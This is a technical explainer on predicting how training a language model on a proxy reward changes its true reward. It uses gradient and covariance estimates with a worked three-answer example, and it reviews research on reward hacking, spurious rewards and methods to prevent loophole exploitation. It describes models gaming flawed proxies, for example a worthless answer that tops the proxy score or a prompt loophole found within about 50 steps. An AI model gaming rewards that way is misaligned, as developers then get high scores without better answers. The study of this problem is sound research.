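# Predicting how an update that optimises a proxy reward changes the true reward

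## The prediction problem and the quantities in it

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a language model, the behaviour is usually a written answer to a prompt. The true reward is the score that developers want to raise, such as an expert's grade. Because experts are slow and expensive, training often uses a cheaper substitute, the proxy reward. The proxy can be a reward model (a second network fitted to human ratings), a language model with grading instructions, or an automatic check such as a set of unit tests.

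Training on a proxy reward nearly always raises the proxy, but it may not raise the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways a model can score higher without giving better answers, such as by making them longer, agreeing with what the user already believes, or inventing justifications. The problem is to predict the effect on the true reward, before or during a training run, without paying an expert to grade every output.

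### Policy, expected reward and advantage

A policy is the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ (its adjustable weights) produces output y on prompt x. In games and robotics, a policy gives the probabilities of actions in each state, and rewards accumulate over many actions. For a language model, we can usually treat the whole answer as a single action with a single reward, which makes the mathematics much simpler.

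The expected reward of a policy is its average score over prompts and over its own answers:

J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ], with x drawn from the prompt distribution D and y from π_θ(· | x)

Putting the true reward in place of R gives J_true, and putting in the proxy gives J_proxy. The advantage of an output is its reward minus the policy's average reward on the same prompt:

A(x, y) = R(x, y) − E[ R(x, y′) ], with y′ drawn from π_θ(· | x)

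A positive advantage means the output earns a higher reward than the policy's average on that prompt. Advantages average to zero on every prompt, and they change when the policy changes, even if the reward function stays fixed.

In an example small enough to work out by hand, a policy can give three answers to a single prompt: a plain one, a good one, and an exploit, which is a worthless answer that gets the top proxy score because of a flaw in the proxy.

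| Answer | Probability | True reward | Proxy reward | True advantage | Proxy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.040 | −0.032 |
| Good | 0.09 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.460 | +0.268 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | −0.540 | +0.468 |

The average true reward is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.54, and the average proxy reward, calculated the same way, is 0.532. A developer who compared only these averages would see nothing wrong. The problem is an answer that the model gives 1% of the time, on which the two rewards strongly disagree. Real language models can also produce rare outputs like this, but the three-answer example leaves out nearly everything else about them.

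### How training on the proxy moves the policy

Most reinforcement learning for language models follows the policy gradient, the direction in parameter space in which expected reward rises fastest. On one prompt, expected reward is the sum of π_θ(y | x) R(x, y) over all outputs. Only the probabilities depend on θ, and the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

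∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

The factor ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction that makes output y more likely. The formula averages these directions, weighting each one by the reward of its output. Subtracting the same constant from every reward on a prompt doesn't change this average, because the probabilities always sum to one and so ∇ log π_θ(y | x) averages to zero. An algorithm can therefore use advantages in place of raw rewards, which makes estimates from a limited sample less noisy.

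An algorithm still needs the average reward on the prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, estimates it by having the model answer the same prompt several times. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, call GRPO the de facto standard for this kind of training. In the three-answer example with groups of eight, the chance that all eight answers are plain is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and such a group provides no training signal because every advantage in it is zero. The exploit is absent from 92% of groups.

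Dividing by the standard deviation changes only the length of the expected step on any single prompt, but across many prompts it changes their relative weights, so a GRPO step does not quite follow the gradient of J_proxy. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyses this for a right-or-wrong reward, where p is the model's chance of success on a prompt. With large groups, training with the division follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p. Compared with a plain average, this gives a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time about 2.3 times as much weight relative to one that it solves half the time. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, and "advantage" below means the undivided quantity. Common optimisers change the step's direction further by rescaling it separately for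 each parameter. A careful prediction therefore has to start from the parameter change that training actually made (or would make), which can differ from the gradient of J_proxy.

One more quantity measures how far a policy has moved. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a new policy π from an old one π_ref is, on a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ], with y drawn from π(· | x)

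KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours outputs that were rare under the old one. Many training set-ups subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this penalty as part of the standard GRPO loss, though Ge and colleagues point to studies with automatically checkable rewards in which training went better without it. Even without a penalty, KL divergence is a useful measure of how far a prediction must extrapolate. But it can be small even when the policy has changed in an important way. If the exploit's probability in the three-answer example doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 at the expense of the plain answer, the divergence from the old policy is about 0.004.

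### The question and its four versions

Let Δθ be the parameter change that training on the proxy produces. The question is then the value of

ΔJ_true = J_true(θ + Δθ) − J_true(θ)

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, ask it in nearly this form: can one tell how robust a proxy is without running the training? They also write the change in terms of probabilities instead of parameters. If Δπ(y | x) is the change in the probability of output y, then

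ΔJ_true = E[ Σ_y Δπ(y | x) R_true(x, y) ], with x drawn from D

This is exact, and it splits the problem into a cheap part and an expensive one. The probability that a language model assigns to a given text is easy to compute before and after an update, so Δπ is available for any output that one cares to look at. The true reward of that output is not. (Nobody can sum over all possible texts either, so any practical method works from a sample.)

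A developer deciding whether to apply the next update needs to predict only the sign of the change in the true reward. Choosing between two proxies, or deciding whether a gain is large enough to be worthwhile, also requires predicting the size of the change. Size is harder to predict, since an estimate can be too large by a factor of three and still have the right sign.

Either can concern one update or a whole run. The change over a run of T updates is just the sum of the one-update changes,

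J_true(θ_T) − J_true(θ_0) = Σ_t [ J_true(θ_{t+1}) − J_true(θ_t) ]

but every term after the first refers to a policy that does not exist yet when the forecaster makes the prediction. That new policy writes different answers, on which the proxy may be better or worse. For a run, even the sign depends on where training stops, because the true reward may climb for a while and then fall as the proxy keeps rising, which is over-optimisation. So there are four versions: the sign for one update, the size for one update, the sign for a run and the size for a run. Evidence that a method handles the easiest of them says little about the hardest.

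### Why true labels are scarce

Predicting the change in true reward is useful because the true reward can't be measured all the time. Wang and colleagues note that, in general, people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe. Ye and Benton consider tasks such as alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy, where a capable person could still judge an output, but few such people exist or each judgement takes too long to keep up with the speed at which models write.

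In their experiments, a strong language model played the expert, so they could train directly on the expert's score, which would be impractical with people. One task was writing short stories, with the open model Qwen3-8B as the policy. The other was planning experiments in alignment research, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Direct training, with up to roughly 100,000 graded samples, raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100 on the stories and by 18 on the plans. If a human grader needed ten minutes per story, 100,000 grades would take almost 17,000 hours, or more than eight working years.

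A few true labels are not enough to measure how a single update changes the true reward, because the labels are noisy. When Ye and Benton had their expert model grade the same story repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Each update in the story task used 64 stories (eight prompts with eight answers each), so 100,000 samples come to roughly 1,600 updates, and a 39-point gain spread over them is about 0.025 points per update. A few new grades taken before and after a typical update cannot detect a change that small. These figures are rough, and a human expert's grades may well vary more than a model's, but the standard deviation of a single grade is more than a hundred times the average change per update.

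### Why no general guarantee exists

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that almost no proxy can be certified once, by comparing it with the true reward, and then trained on freely. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if moving from one policy to another can raise expected reward under one function and lower it under the other. Their main theorem covers any set of policies that has some volume in the space of action probabilities, including the set of all stochastic policies, which choose their actions at random with fixed probabilities. On such a set, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or the two rank all the policies identically.

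Ranking all policies identically is a far stronger condition than ranking all answers identically. If the proxy in the three-answer example is repaired so that the exploit scores 0, both rewards rank the good answer first, the plain one second and the exploit last. But if an update moves 0.006 of probability from the good answer and 0.004 from the exploit to the plain answer, the repaired proxy's average rises from 0.5220 to 0.5222 while the true average falls from 0.540 to 0.539. The averages move in opposite directions because the repaired proxy undervalues the good answer relative to the other two. A policy is a mixture of answers, so its average reward depends on the answers' relative values as well as their order.

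Restricting the set of policies restores the guarantee only if the restriction is severe. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when the set includes only policies that come close to the best achievable reward, or only policies that are almost deterministic. On a finite set of policies, non-trivial safe proxies do exist, apart from a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies. In one of the 2022 paper's examples, a robot either cleans or skips each of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that counts only two of the rooms never reverses the true order of the robot's eight possible plans. But the guarantee fails if the robot can clean a room with some probability. Switching from always cleaning only the uncounted room to cleaning only one counted room half the time raises the proxy from 0 to 0.5 and cuts the true reward from 1 to 0.5.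 Gradient training adjusts probabilities continuously, so results about finite sets give little assurance about it.

The theorem shows that hacking could happen, but Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair is far from a guarantee of it. They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts every reversal, however small and however unlikely training is to find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition as too restrictive and uses one based on correlation instead. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions. A language model with a limit on output length meets that condition, but the policies that one particular network can represent may have no volume in the space of all policies. For infinite sets without volume, the 2022 paper gives some examples where the theorem's conclusion holds and others where it fails. In the repaired example,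 ordinary training on the proxy would not make the harmful move, because the good answer has the highest proxy advantage and training would make it more common.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same theorem using the gradients of the two expected rewards, an approach that is more useful for prediction. If both gradients are nonzero at a given policy, either they point in the same direction or some small change of policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other. If the directions agree everywhere, the two rewards rank all policies alike. Otherwise, at some policy, there is a direction of change that raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. The practical question is whether the proxy's update has a component along such a direction at the current policy.

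Any useful prediction therefore has to fix a starting policy and limit how much it changes. In the original three-answer example, moving 0.01 of probability from the plain answer to the good one raises the proxy by 0.003 and the true reward by 0.005. Moving it to the exploit instead raises the proxy by more, 0.005, but lowers the true reward by 0.005. The reward functions are the same in both cases, so the effect on the true reward depends on how the update divides the probability between the two answers, which depends on how often the current policy produces each of them.

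## Prediction from the gradient of the true reward

For a small enough update, expected true reward is almost a linear function of the parameters. The simplest prediction is therefore the slope of the true reward times the distance moved:

ΔJ_true ≈ ∇J_true(θ) · Δθ

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies each parameter's slope by the change in that parameter and adds up the results. This gradient estimate needs true labels only for outputs of the current policy, so a developer can calculate it before deciding whether to apply the update.

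### The estimate and its error

Taylor's theorem gives the part that the estimate leaves out:

ΔJ_true = ∇J_true(θ) · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of J_true at some point on the straight line from θ to θ + Δθ. If H never stretches a vector by more than a factor L along that line, the error is at most ½ L ‖Δθ‖². A step ten times as long makes the prediction ten times as large and the possible error a hundred times as large. For a plain gradient step, Δθ = α ∇J_proxy, the predicted sign is certain to be right if the prediction is positive and

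α < 2 ‖∇J_true‖ cos φ / (L ‖∇J_proxy‖)

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The closer they are to perpendicular, the shorter the step for which one can trust the sign. Nobody knows L for a large network, so the bound mostly helps to explain failures after the fact.

Calculating the estimate takes four steps:

1. Sample outputs from the current policy.
2. Obtain a true label for each output, and convert the labels to true advantages.
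3. Put the true advantages where the proxy advantages stood in the policy gradient, by averaging A_true(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) over the sample.
4. Take the inner product of the result with Δθ.

One can approximate the last two steps without storing a second gradient the size of the network. For a small update, ∇ log π_θ(y | x) · Δθ is approximately the change in the log-probability of y, so it is enough to compute each labelled output's log-probability under the old and new parameters, multiply the difference by the true advantage, and average the results.

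The prompts in step 1 can differ from the training prompts. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update computed on mathematics problems also changes its answers to coding questions. If the true gradient is estimated on coding questions, the prediction includes this side effect.

The inner product equals ‖∇J_true‖ ‖Δθ‖ cos φ, where φ is now the angle between the true gradient and the update. Only the angle affects the sign, so the estimate predicts a gain when φ is below 90 degrees and a loss when it is above. The idea predates its use on language models. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018), Du and colleagues judged when an auxiliary task, an extra training objective, was helping a network learn its main task by using the cosine between the two tasks' gradients. A proxy reward is much like an auxiliary task, except that with a proxy reward,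 labels for the main task are scarce.

That scarcity makes the cosine a poor statistic, because sampling noise lengthens both estimated gradients and so pulls their cosine towards zero. The noise doesn't change the average of their inner product, as long as the two estimates come from separate samples.

### The three-answer example

Suppose the policy in the three-answer example has one adjustable number per answer, called a logit. The policy turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The slope of expected reward with respect to an answer's logit is the answer's probability times its advantage.

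| Answer | True gradient | Proxy gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.0360 | −0.0288 | +0.001037 |
| Good | +0.0414 | +0.0241 | +0.000999 |
| Exploit | −0.0054 | +0.0047 | −0.000025 |

The products add up to 0.0020, and the two gradients are about 16 degrees apart. The exploit has little effect, even though the two rewards differ most on it. Its probability of 0.01 is a factor in both gradients, so its product includes the square of that probability, 0.0001.

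A step of size 1 along the proxy gradient should therefore raise the true reward by 0.0020, and recomputing the probabilities after the step gives a rise of 0.0021. The predicted rise is 0.020 for a step of size 10 and 0.20 for a step of size 100, while the actual rises are 0.025 and 0.42. The error grows about 110-fold between sizes 1 and 10, close to the 100-fold growth of an error proportional to the square of the step size. The predictions are too low here because the good answer becomes more common during the step, and a given change in its logit then changes its probability more.

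With the same two rewards, a different starting policy can reverse the sign of the inner product between their gradients. If the model gives the plain answer 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time, the inner product is −0.0010 and the gradients are about 100 degrees apart. A step of size 1 then raises the proxy reward by 0.0065 and lowers the true reward by 0.0011.

In this example, using the gradient also takes far fewer labels. About 42 outputs with true labels are enough to put the predicted rise of 0.0020 two standard errors above zero. Detecting the actual rise equally well by comparing average true reward before and after the step would take roughly 44,000 labelled outputs from each policy. The gradient estimate needs fewer labels because it calculates exactly how the update shifts each output's probability, so sampling is needed only to estimate the value of the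 outputs. These counts assume perfect labels and known averages. The smaller sample also has a weakness, since there is a 66% chance that 42 outputs will contain no exploit.

### Using the same outputs twice

The obvious way to save effort is to label the outputs that the training step has already used. This biases the prediction. Suppose a developer estimates both gradients from the same n independent outputs:

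ĝ_true = (1/n) Σ_i A_true(y_i) ∇ log π(y_i)
ĝ_proxy = (1/n) Σ_j A_proxy(y_j) ∇ log π(y_j)

Their inner product is a sum over n² pairs of outputs. In n(n − 1) of those pairs the two outputs are different and independent, so each pair contributes ∇J_true · ∇J_proxy on average. In the remaining n pairs an output meets itself. The expected product is therefore

E[ ĝ_true · ĝ_proxy ] = (1 − 1/n) ∇J_true · ∇J_proxy + (1/n) E[ A_true A_proxy ‖∇ log π‖² ]

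The second term measures how well the two rewards agree on the sampled outputs, weighted by how strongly each output affects the parameters. It is positive when they mostly agree, even if the update doesn't improve the true reward on new outputs. This is the same problem as testing a model on its training data, because the sampled outputs are the ones the update has affected most.

In the original three-answer example, the expectation in the second term is 0.0137, almost seven times the true inner product of 0.0020. The estimate therefore averages 0.0035 with n = 8 and 0.0022 with n = 64. When the rewards mostly disagree, the bias exaggerates the predicted loss of true reward. For the policy that exploits 10% of the time, the estimate with n = 8 averages −0.0027 instead of −0.0010.

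The bias is probably worse in a real language model. The squared gradient of a long answer adds up contributions from hundreds or thousands of tokens (the word pieces that a model writes one at a time), while the gradients of two unrelated answers may have little in common. The self-pairs could then dominate the estimate, making it positive for nearly any proxy that agrees with the expert on average. To remove the bias without extra labels, the expert can grade freshly sampled outputs instead of the training batch. The estimated true gradient is then independent of Δθ, so its product with Δθ is unbiased however the optimiser arrived at the update.

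### What the optimiser actually applies

Predicting the change in true reward from ∇J_proxy instead of the actual update can give the wrong sign. The most common optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient (m) and squared gradient (v), and changes the parameter in proportion to m/√v. On the first step this ratio is +1 or −1 for every parameter with a nonzero gradient, so the size of the gradient has no effect. Suppose a model has two parameters, a true gradient of (1, −2) and a proxy gradient of (3, 1). The inner product of the two gradients is +1, which predicts a gain in true reward. But Adam increases both parameters by the learning rate, and the inner product of the true gradient with that step is −1 times the learning rate, which predicts a loss. On later steps m also includes gradients from earlier batches, so the model may keep moving in a direction that would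 not follow from the current batch alone.

Clipping is a second source of difference. GRPO usually takes several gradient steps on one batch of outputs. For each token it tracks the ratio ρ of the current probability to the probability when the model wrote the batch, and it maximises

min( ρ A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where ε is often 0.2. Once a token with positive advantage has become more than 20% likelier, its gradient drops to zero, as does that of a token with negative advantage that has become more than 20% less likely. On the first step every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. A prediction made from that first gradient will therefore miss whatever clipping does on later steps.

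Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation can also magnify rare rewards. If one answer in a group of sixteen earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the division raises that answer's advantage from 0.94 to nearly 3.9. A proxy that rewards one answer in a thousand therefore has a strong effect on the update in the few groups that contain such an answer.

The updated parameters already include all three effects, so subtracting the old parameters from them gives the correct Δθ. This requires running the update on a copy of the model, which costs little compared with expert grading.

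### Random rewards that raised accuracy

Random rewards are a good test of first-order reasoning. If a coin toss decides each reward, the advantages are independent of the outputs and average zero. The expected proxy gradient is then zero, and so is its inner product with any true gradient. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on coin-toss rewards with GRPO. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1, and rewarding any answer inside a box raised it by 13.8.

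The result depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to "code reasoning", in which the model writes Python in its answer without being able to run it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards, and it was roughly twice as accurate when it did. Without any reinforcement learning, forcing the model to begin its answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points. So the model already had a better way of answering, and any update that made it answer that way more often would have raised its score.

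Researchers still disagree about why random rewards push the model in a particular direction. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, tentatively in the first version of their paper and more firmly in the revised abstract of February 2026. They prove that the expected gradient under random rewards is zero without clipping and generally nonzero with it. They also argue that clipping favours outputs the model is already likely to produce. The upper limit for a token with probability 0.85 would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, whereas a token with probability 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. In their main comparison, random rewards gave no robust gain without clipping. But when they deleted the clipping term from the code, the results varied greatly with the random seed, and some runs still reached high accuracy.

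Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and reached the opposite conclusion. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose with clipping off and could fall with it on. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This ratio doesn't show that the correction is negligible, because under random rewards the larger part averages to zero. If the correction always pointed the same way, its accumulated effect would match the accumulated noise from the larger part after about 17², or 290, updates, and the original runs lasted 300 steps. The new training runs are better evidence, though their results also vary between seeds.

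Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to random rewards doing less damage to strong models. They measure damage by how much advantage correct answers lose to mislabelling. For a group of G answers of which n_c are correct, the expected damage is n_c(G − n_c)/G. This equals the total advantage that correct answers would have received under accurate rewards, so the average push towards correct answers is zero however strong the model is. Less damage may explain why strong models train more smoothly, but it does not explain the gain.

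A different objection is that the benchmark was compromised. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems. It completed none of the problems from a benchmark released after the model. When they trained on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. They also found that the usual chat format lowers the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restores the score it gets without that format.

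Chen and colleagues reply that a distilled Llama model (one trained to imitate a stronger model's answers) gained too, going from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before its training collapsed. But they also report that both the base model and the teacher of that Llama show contamination on MATH-500, so it is a weak counterexample. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation explanation and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the training prompts matter as well. With random rewards on general chat prompts instead of mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math barely improves on MATH and declines on AMC, another set of competition problems. Contamination and the chat format probably account for a good part of the 21 points, but they don't explain why an uninformative reward moved the model towards those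 answers.

Training on a proxy can change the true reward even when the two are uncorrelated. A developer who looked only at the correlation would have predicted no change. An estimate that uses the gradient of the true reward and the actual update Δθ would include any drift from clipping or momentum, though on MATH-500 that drift might consist of better recall.

The second-order remainder matters here too, because there is no larger first-order effect to mask it. When Chen and colleagues trained with random rewards, entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's outputs are, fell with clipping and rose without it. A published first-order formula implies that entropy would not change, and they attribute the difference to clipping and to the higher-order terms that the formula drops. Similarly, in the three-answer example, if eight sampled answers receive advantages of +1 or −1 at random, the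 predicted effect of a plain step of size 1 is zero on average. But the true reward rises by about 0.0007 on average, because random changes to the logits tend to move probability from the dominant plain answer to the good one.

### Scoring single rollouts

A plain gradient update is a sum over outputs, so the gradient estimate of the change in true reward is too. Each output's term is the inner product of the true reward's gradient with that output's contribution to the update. If the term is negative, training on that output should lower the true reward, at least to first order.

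Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, use this decomposition to clean up training batches. They work with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO took its clipping. In each round the policy acts for a while and stores its rollouts, the records of what it did and what reward followed. Hu and colleagues score record i as

I_i = ∇f(θ) · ∇L(θ, z_i)

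where L(θ, z_i) is the record's term in the training objective and f is the average of log π_θ(a | s) times the estimated advantage over the whole batch. At the start of a round, the gradient of f is the ordinary policy gradient. Their method drops some or all of the records with negative scores, trains on the rest, and starts again with new data.

In six simulated tasks, from a grid game to a walking robot, filtered training needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO. Dropping a similar fraction of records at random did much worse than ordinary training, so the scores are informative. In the grid game, checks against repeated simulations showed that the most harmful records tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates, often with the wrong sign. Removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because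 the effects of records don't simply add up. Some interaction is to be expected, because the quadratic remainder of a finite step contains products between different records.

They also trained the language model GPT-Neo 2.7B to write less toxic text, scoring whole answers instead of single actions. Filtering removed about half the data and cut total running time to roughly a quarter. It also reduced toxicity on a different test set, as measured by a different detector, which is some evidence that the model learned more than how to score well on the classifier used to train it.

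However, the method doesn't fully guard against a bad proxy, because its target f uses the same rewards as the training objective. A record therefore scores badly when it conflicts with the rest of the batch. If most of the batch's learning signal comes from an exploit, the filter will keep the exploit and may discard honest answers. To predict the effect on the true reward, f must use advantages computed from the true reward for at least a sample of the records. Using the same batch of n records for both gradients also brings back the self-pair, which adds A_i² ‖∇ log π‖²/n to each record's score. This term is never negative, so every record looks slightly more helpful than it is.

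Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores treat Adam as plain gradient descent, and that a score can't be clearly interpreted as what would have happened without the record. Each score also covers only one round and ignores how the record affects what the policy does in later rounds.

### Restricting updates to a trusted direction

Estimating the gradient normally requires new true-reward labels for every policy one wants to check. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead collect good data once, learn from it which directions the parameters should move in, and restrict later updates to those directions.

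They begin with a few supervised training steps on clean data. For each weight matrix they take the resulting change and split it, using a singular value decomposition, into separate directions ranked by how much of the change each one carries. The top K output directions form the columns of a matrix U. During reinforcement learning on the proxy, they replace each gradient G with

G∥ = U Λ Uᵀ G

where Λ is a diagonal matrix that gives larger directions more weight. The projection discards any part of the gradient that would change the layer's output in some other direction.

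The idea came from comparing an honest run with one that learned to exploit its reward. In the honest run, the main direction of change at step 20 had a cosine of about 0.8 with the main direction at step 80. In the other run, the average cosine was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

In their main experiment, Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 mathematics problems. The prompt contained a loophole that let the model earn reward without solving the problem, and the true reward was the score with the loophole removed. They compared their projection with ordinary training and with two methods that discourage unstable solutions, gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation.

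| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Under ordinary training, the model found the loophole within about 50 steps. With K = 1 it still did not rely on the loophole after 400 steps, but with K = 5 and K = 10 it began to at about step 200. If the batch settings count sampled answers, as they usually do, two epochs are about 190 steps, so the last column would show the K = 5 and K = 10 versions just before they began to rely on the loophole. Deng and colleagues call the work a preliminary study, and it covers one model and one loophole.

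The projection is also a looser check than the gradient estimate because it ignores sign. The matrix U Λ Uᵀ keeps the part of the gradient that lies along a trusted direction, whether it points forwards or backwards, so it does not filter out an update that undoes the clean training. The filtered step still raises the proxy to first order, unless the projection removes the gradient entirely. Whether it also raises the true reward depends on how much of the true gradient lies in the chosen directions, and on whether the clean examples still give the right directions after the policy has moved from its starting point.

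## Prediction from the covariance of the two rewards

The gradient estimate needs access to the model's parameters and to the update itself. A simpler first-order estimate uses only the proxy and true rewards of a sample of outputs, so one can compute it for a model that one can query but not inspect, and before choosing an optimiser or a learning rate. It requires an assumption about how training changes each output's probability.

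### From probability changes to a covariance

Ye and Benton assume that training raises or lowers each output's probability independently, in proportion to that probability and to the output's proxy advantage:

Δπ(y | x) ≈ η π(y | x) A_proxy(x, y)

Here η is a positive number that stands for the strength of the update. The changes add up to zero on every prompt, as they must, because advantages average to zero. Putting them into the exact formula for ΔJ_true in terms of probabilities gives

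ΔJ_true ≈ η E[ A_proxy(x, y) R_true(x, y) ] = η E[ A_proxy(x, y) A_true(x, y) ]

The second step replaces the true reward with the true advantage. This doesn't change the estimate, because on each prompt the two differ by a constant and A_proxy averages to zero. Both advantages average to zero on each prompt, so the average of their product is the covariance of the two rewards. The estimate is therefore η times this within-prompt covariance, averaged over prompts.

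In the three-answer example, the calculation is short:

| Answer | Probability | Product of advantages | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90 | +0.00128 | +0.00115 |
| Good | 0.09 | +0.12328 | +0.01110 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | −0.25272 | −0.00253 |

The contributions add up to 0.0097, so the estimate predicts a gain of 0.0097 at η = 1.

To estimate the covariance from real outputs, one samples several answers to each prompt and scores each answer with both rewards. One then subtracts the prompt's average for each reward from the scores, multiplies each answer's two differences together, and divides the sum of these products by the number of answers minus one. Dividing by the number of answers would make the estimate too small on average, by an eighth with eight answers per prompt, because the averages are estimated from the same answers.

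About 81 labelled outputs would put the covariance in the example two standard errors above zero, if the labels are perfect and the averages are known. That is twice as many as the gradient estimate needed under the same assumptions, because rare answers with large advantages have more weight in the covariance and make the average noisier. There is still a 44% chance that 81 outputs contain no exploit.

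### The exact slope of an exponential tilt

For one kind of policy change, the assumption becomes exact as the change shrinks. An exponential tilt multiplies each output's probability by an exponential of its proxy reward and renormalises:

π_η(y | x) = π(y | x) exp( η R_proxy(x, y) ) / Z(η)

where Z(η) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy also maximises expected proxy reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from π. A training run with a KL penalty would therefore end there if it optimised perfectly and the network could represent the result.

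On a single prompt, the expected true reward of the tilted policy is a fraction, N(η)/Z(η), with

N(η) = Σ_y π(y | x) exp( η R_proxy(x, y) ) R_true(x, y)

Differentiating with respect to η puts an extra factor R_proxy into every term of N and of Z. The quotient rule then gives

d/dη E_η[ R_true ] = E_η[ R_true R_proxy ] − E_η[ R_true ] E_η[ R_proxy ] = Cov_η( R_true, R_proxy )

where the subscript means that the outputs come from the tilted policy. This is a standard identity in statistics. *Bridge-Anchored Partial Identification of a Target Mean under Outcome-Model Drift* (2026), which concerns a different problem, proves it the same way as a preliminary lemma. At η = 0 the tilted policy is the current one, so the covariance is the exact rate at which the true reward starts to change.

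In the three-answer example, recomputing the probabilities after a tilt with η = 1 gives a gain of 0.0106, compared with the predicted 0.0097. At η = 0.1 the gain is 0.00098, and the prediction is within 1% of it.

If we replace the true reward with the proxy in the identity, the slope becomes the variance of the proxy, which is never negative, so the expected proxy reward cannot fall as η grows. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the identity to describe when the two rewards diverge. Over any range of η where their covariance is zero or negative, the expected proxy reward can keep rising while the expected true reward stays flat or falls.

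The proxy's own slope also helps with a practical difficulty, which is that nothing in a real training run is labelled η. The proxy's gain is cheap to measure, and dividing one slope by the other removes η:

ΔJ_true / ΔJ_proxy ≈ E[ Cov(R_true, R_proxy) ] / E[ Var(R_proxy) ]

with both the covariance and the variance taken within prompts. This ratio is 1.015 in the three-answer example. The tilt with η = 1 raises the proxy by 0.0111, so the ratio predicts a true gain of 0.0112.

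One can also split the covariance to see what the proxy's mistakes cost. If the proxy is the true reward plus an error, then

Cov(R_true, R_proxy) = Var(R_true) + Cov(R_true, error)

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a covariance between true reward and reward error in the same way, to bound how much true reward a policy loses when it is tilted by a fitted reward instead of the true one. An error uncorrelated with the true reward causes no loss to first order. In the three-answer example, the true reward has variance 0.0234, and its covariance with the error offsets 0.0137 of that. The exploit accounts for 0.0054 of the offset, and the good answer, which the proxy scores at 0.8 instead of 1, accounts for the other 0.0083. So for a small tilt, a modest error on a fairly common answer can do more harm than a large error on a rare one.

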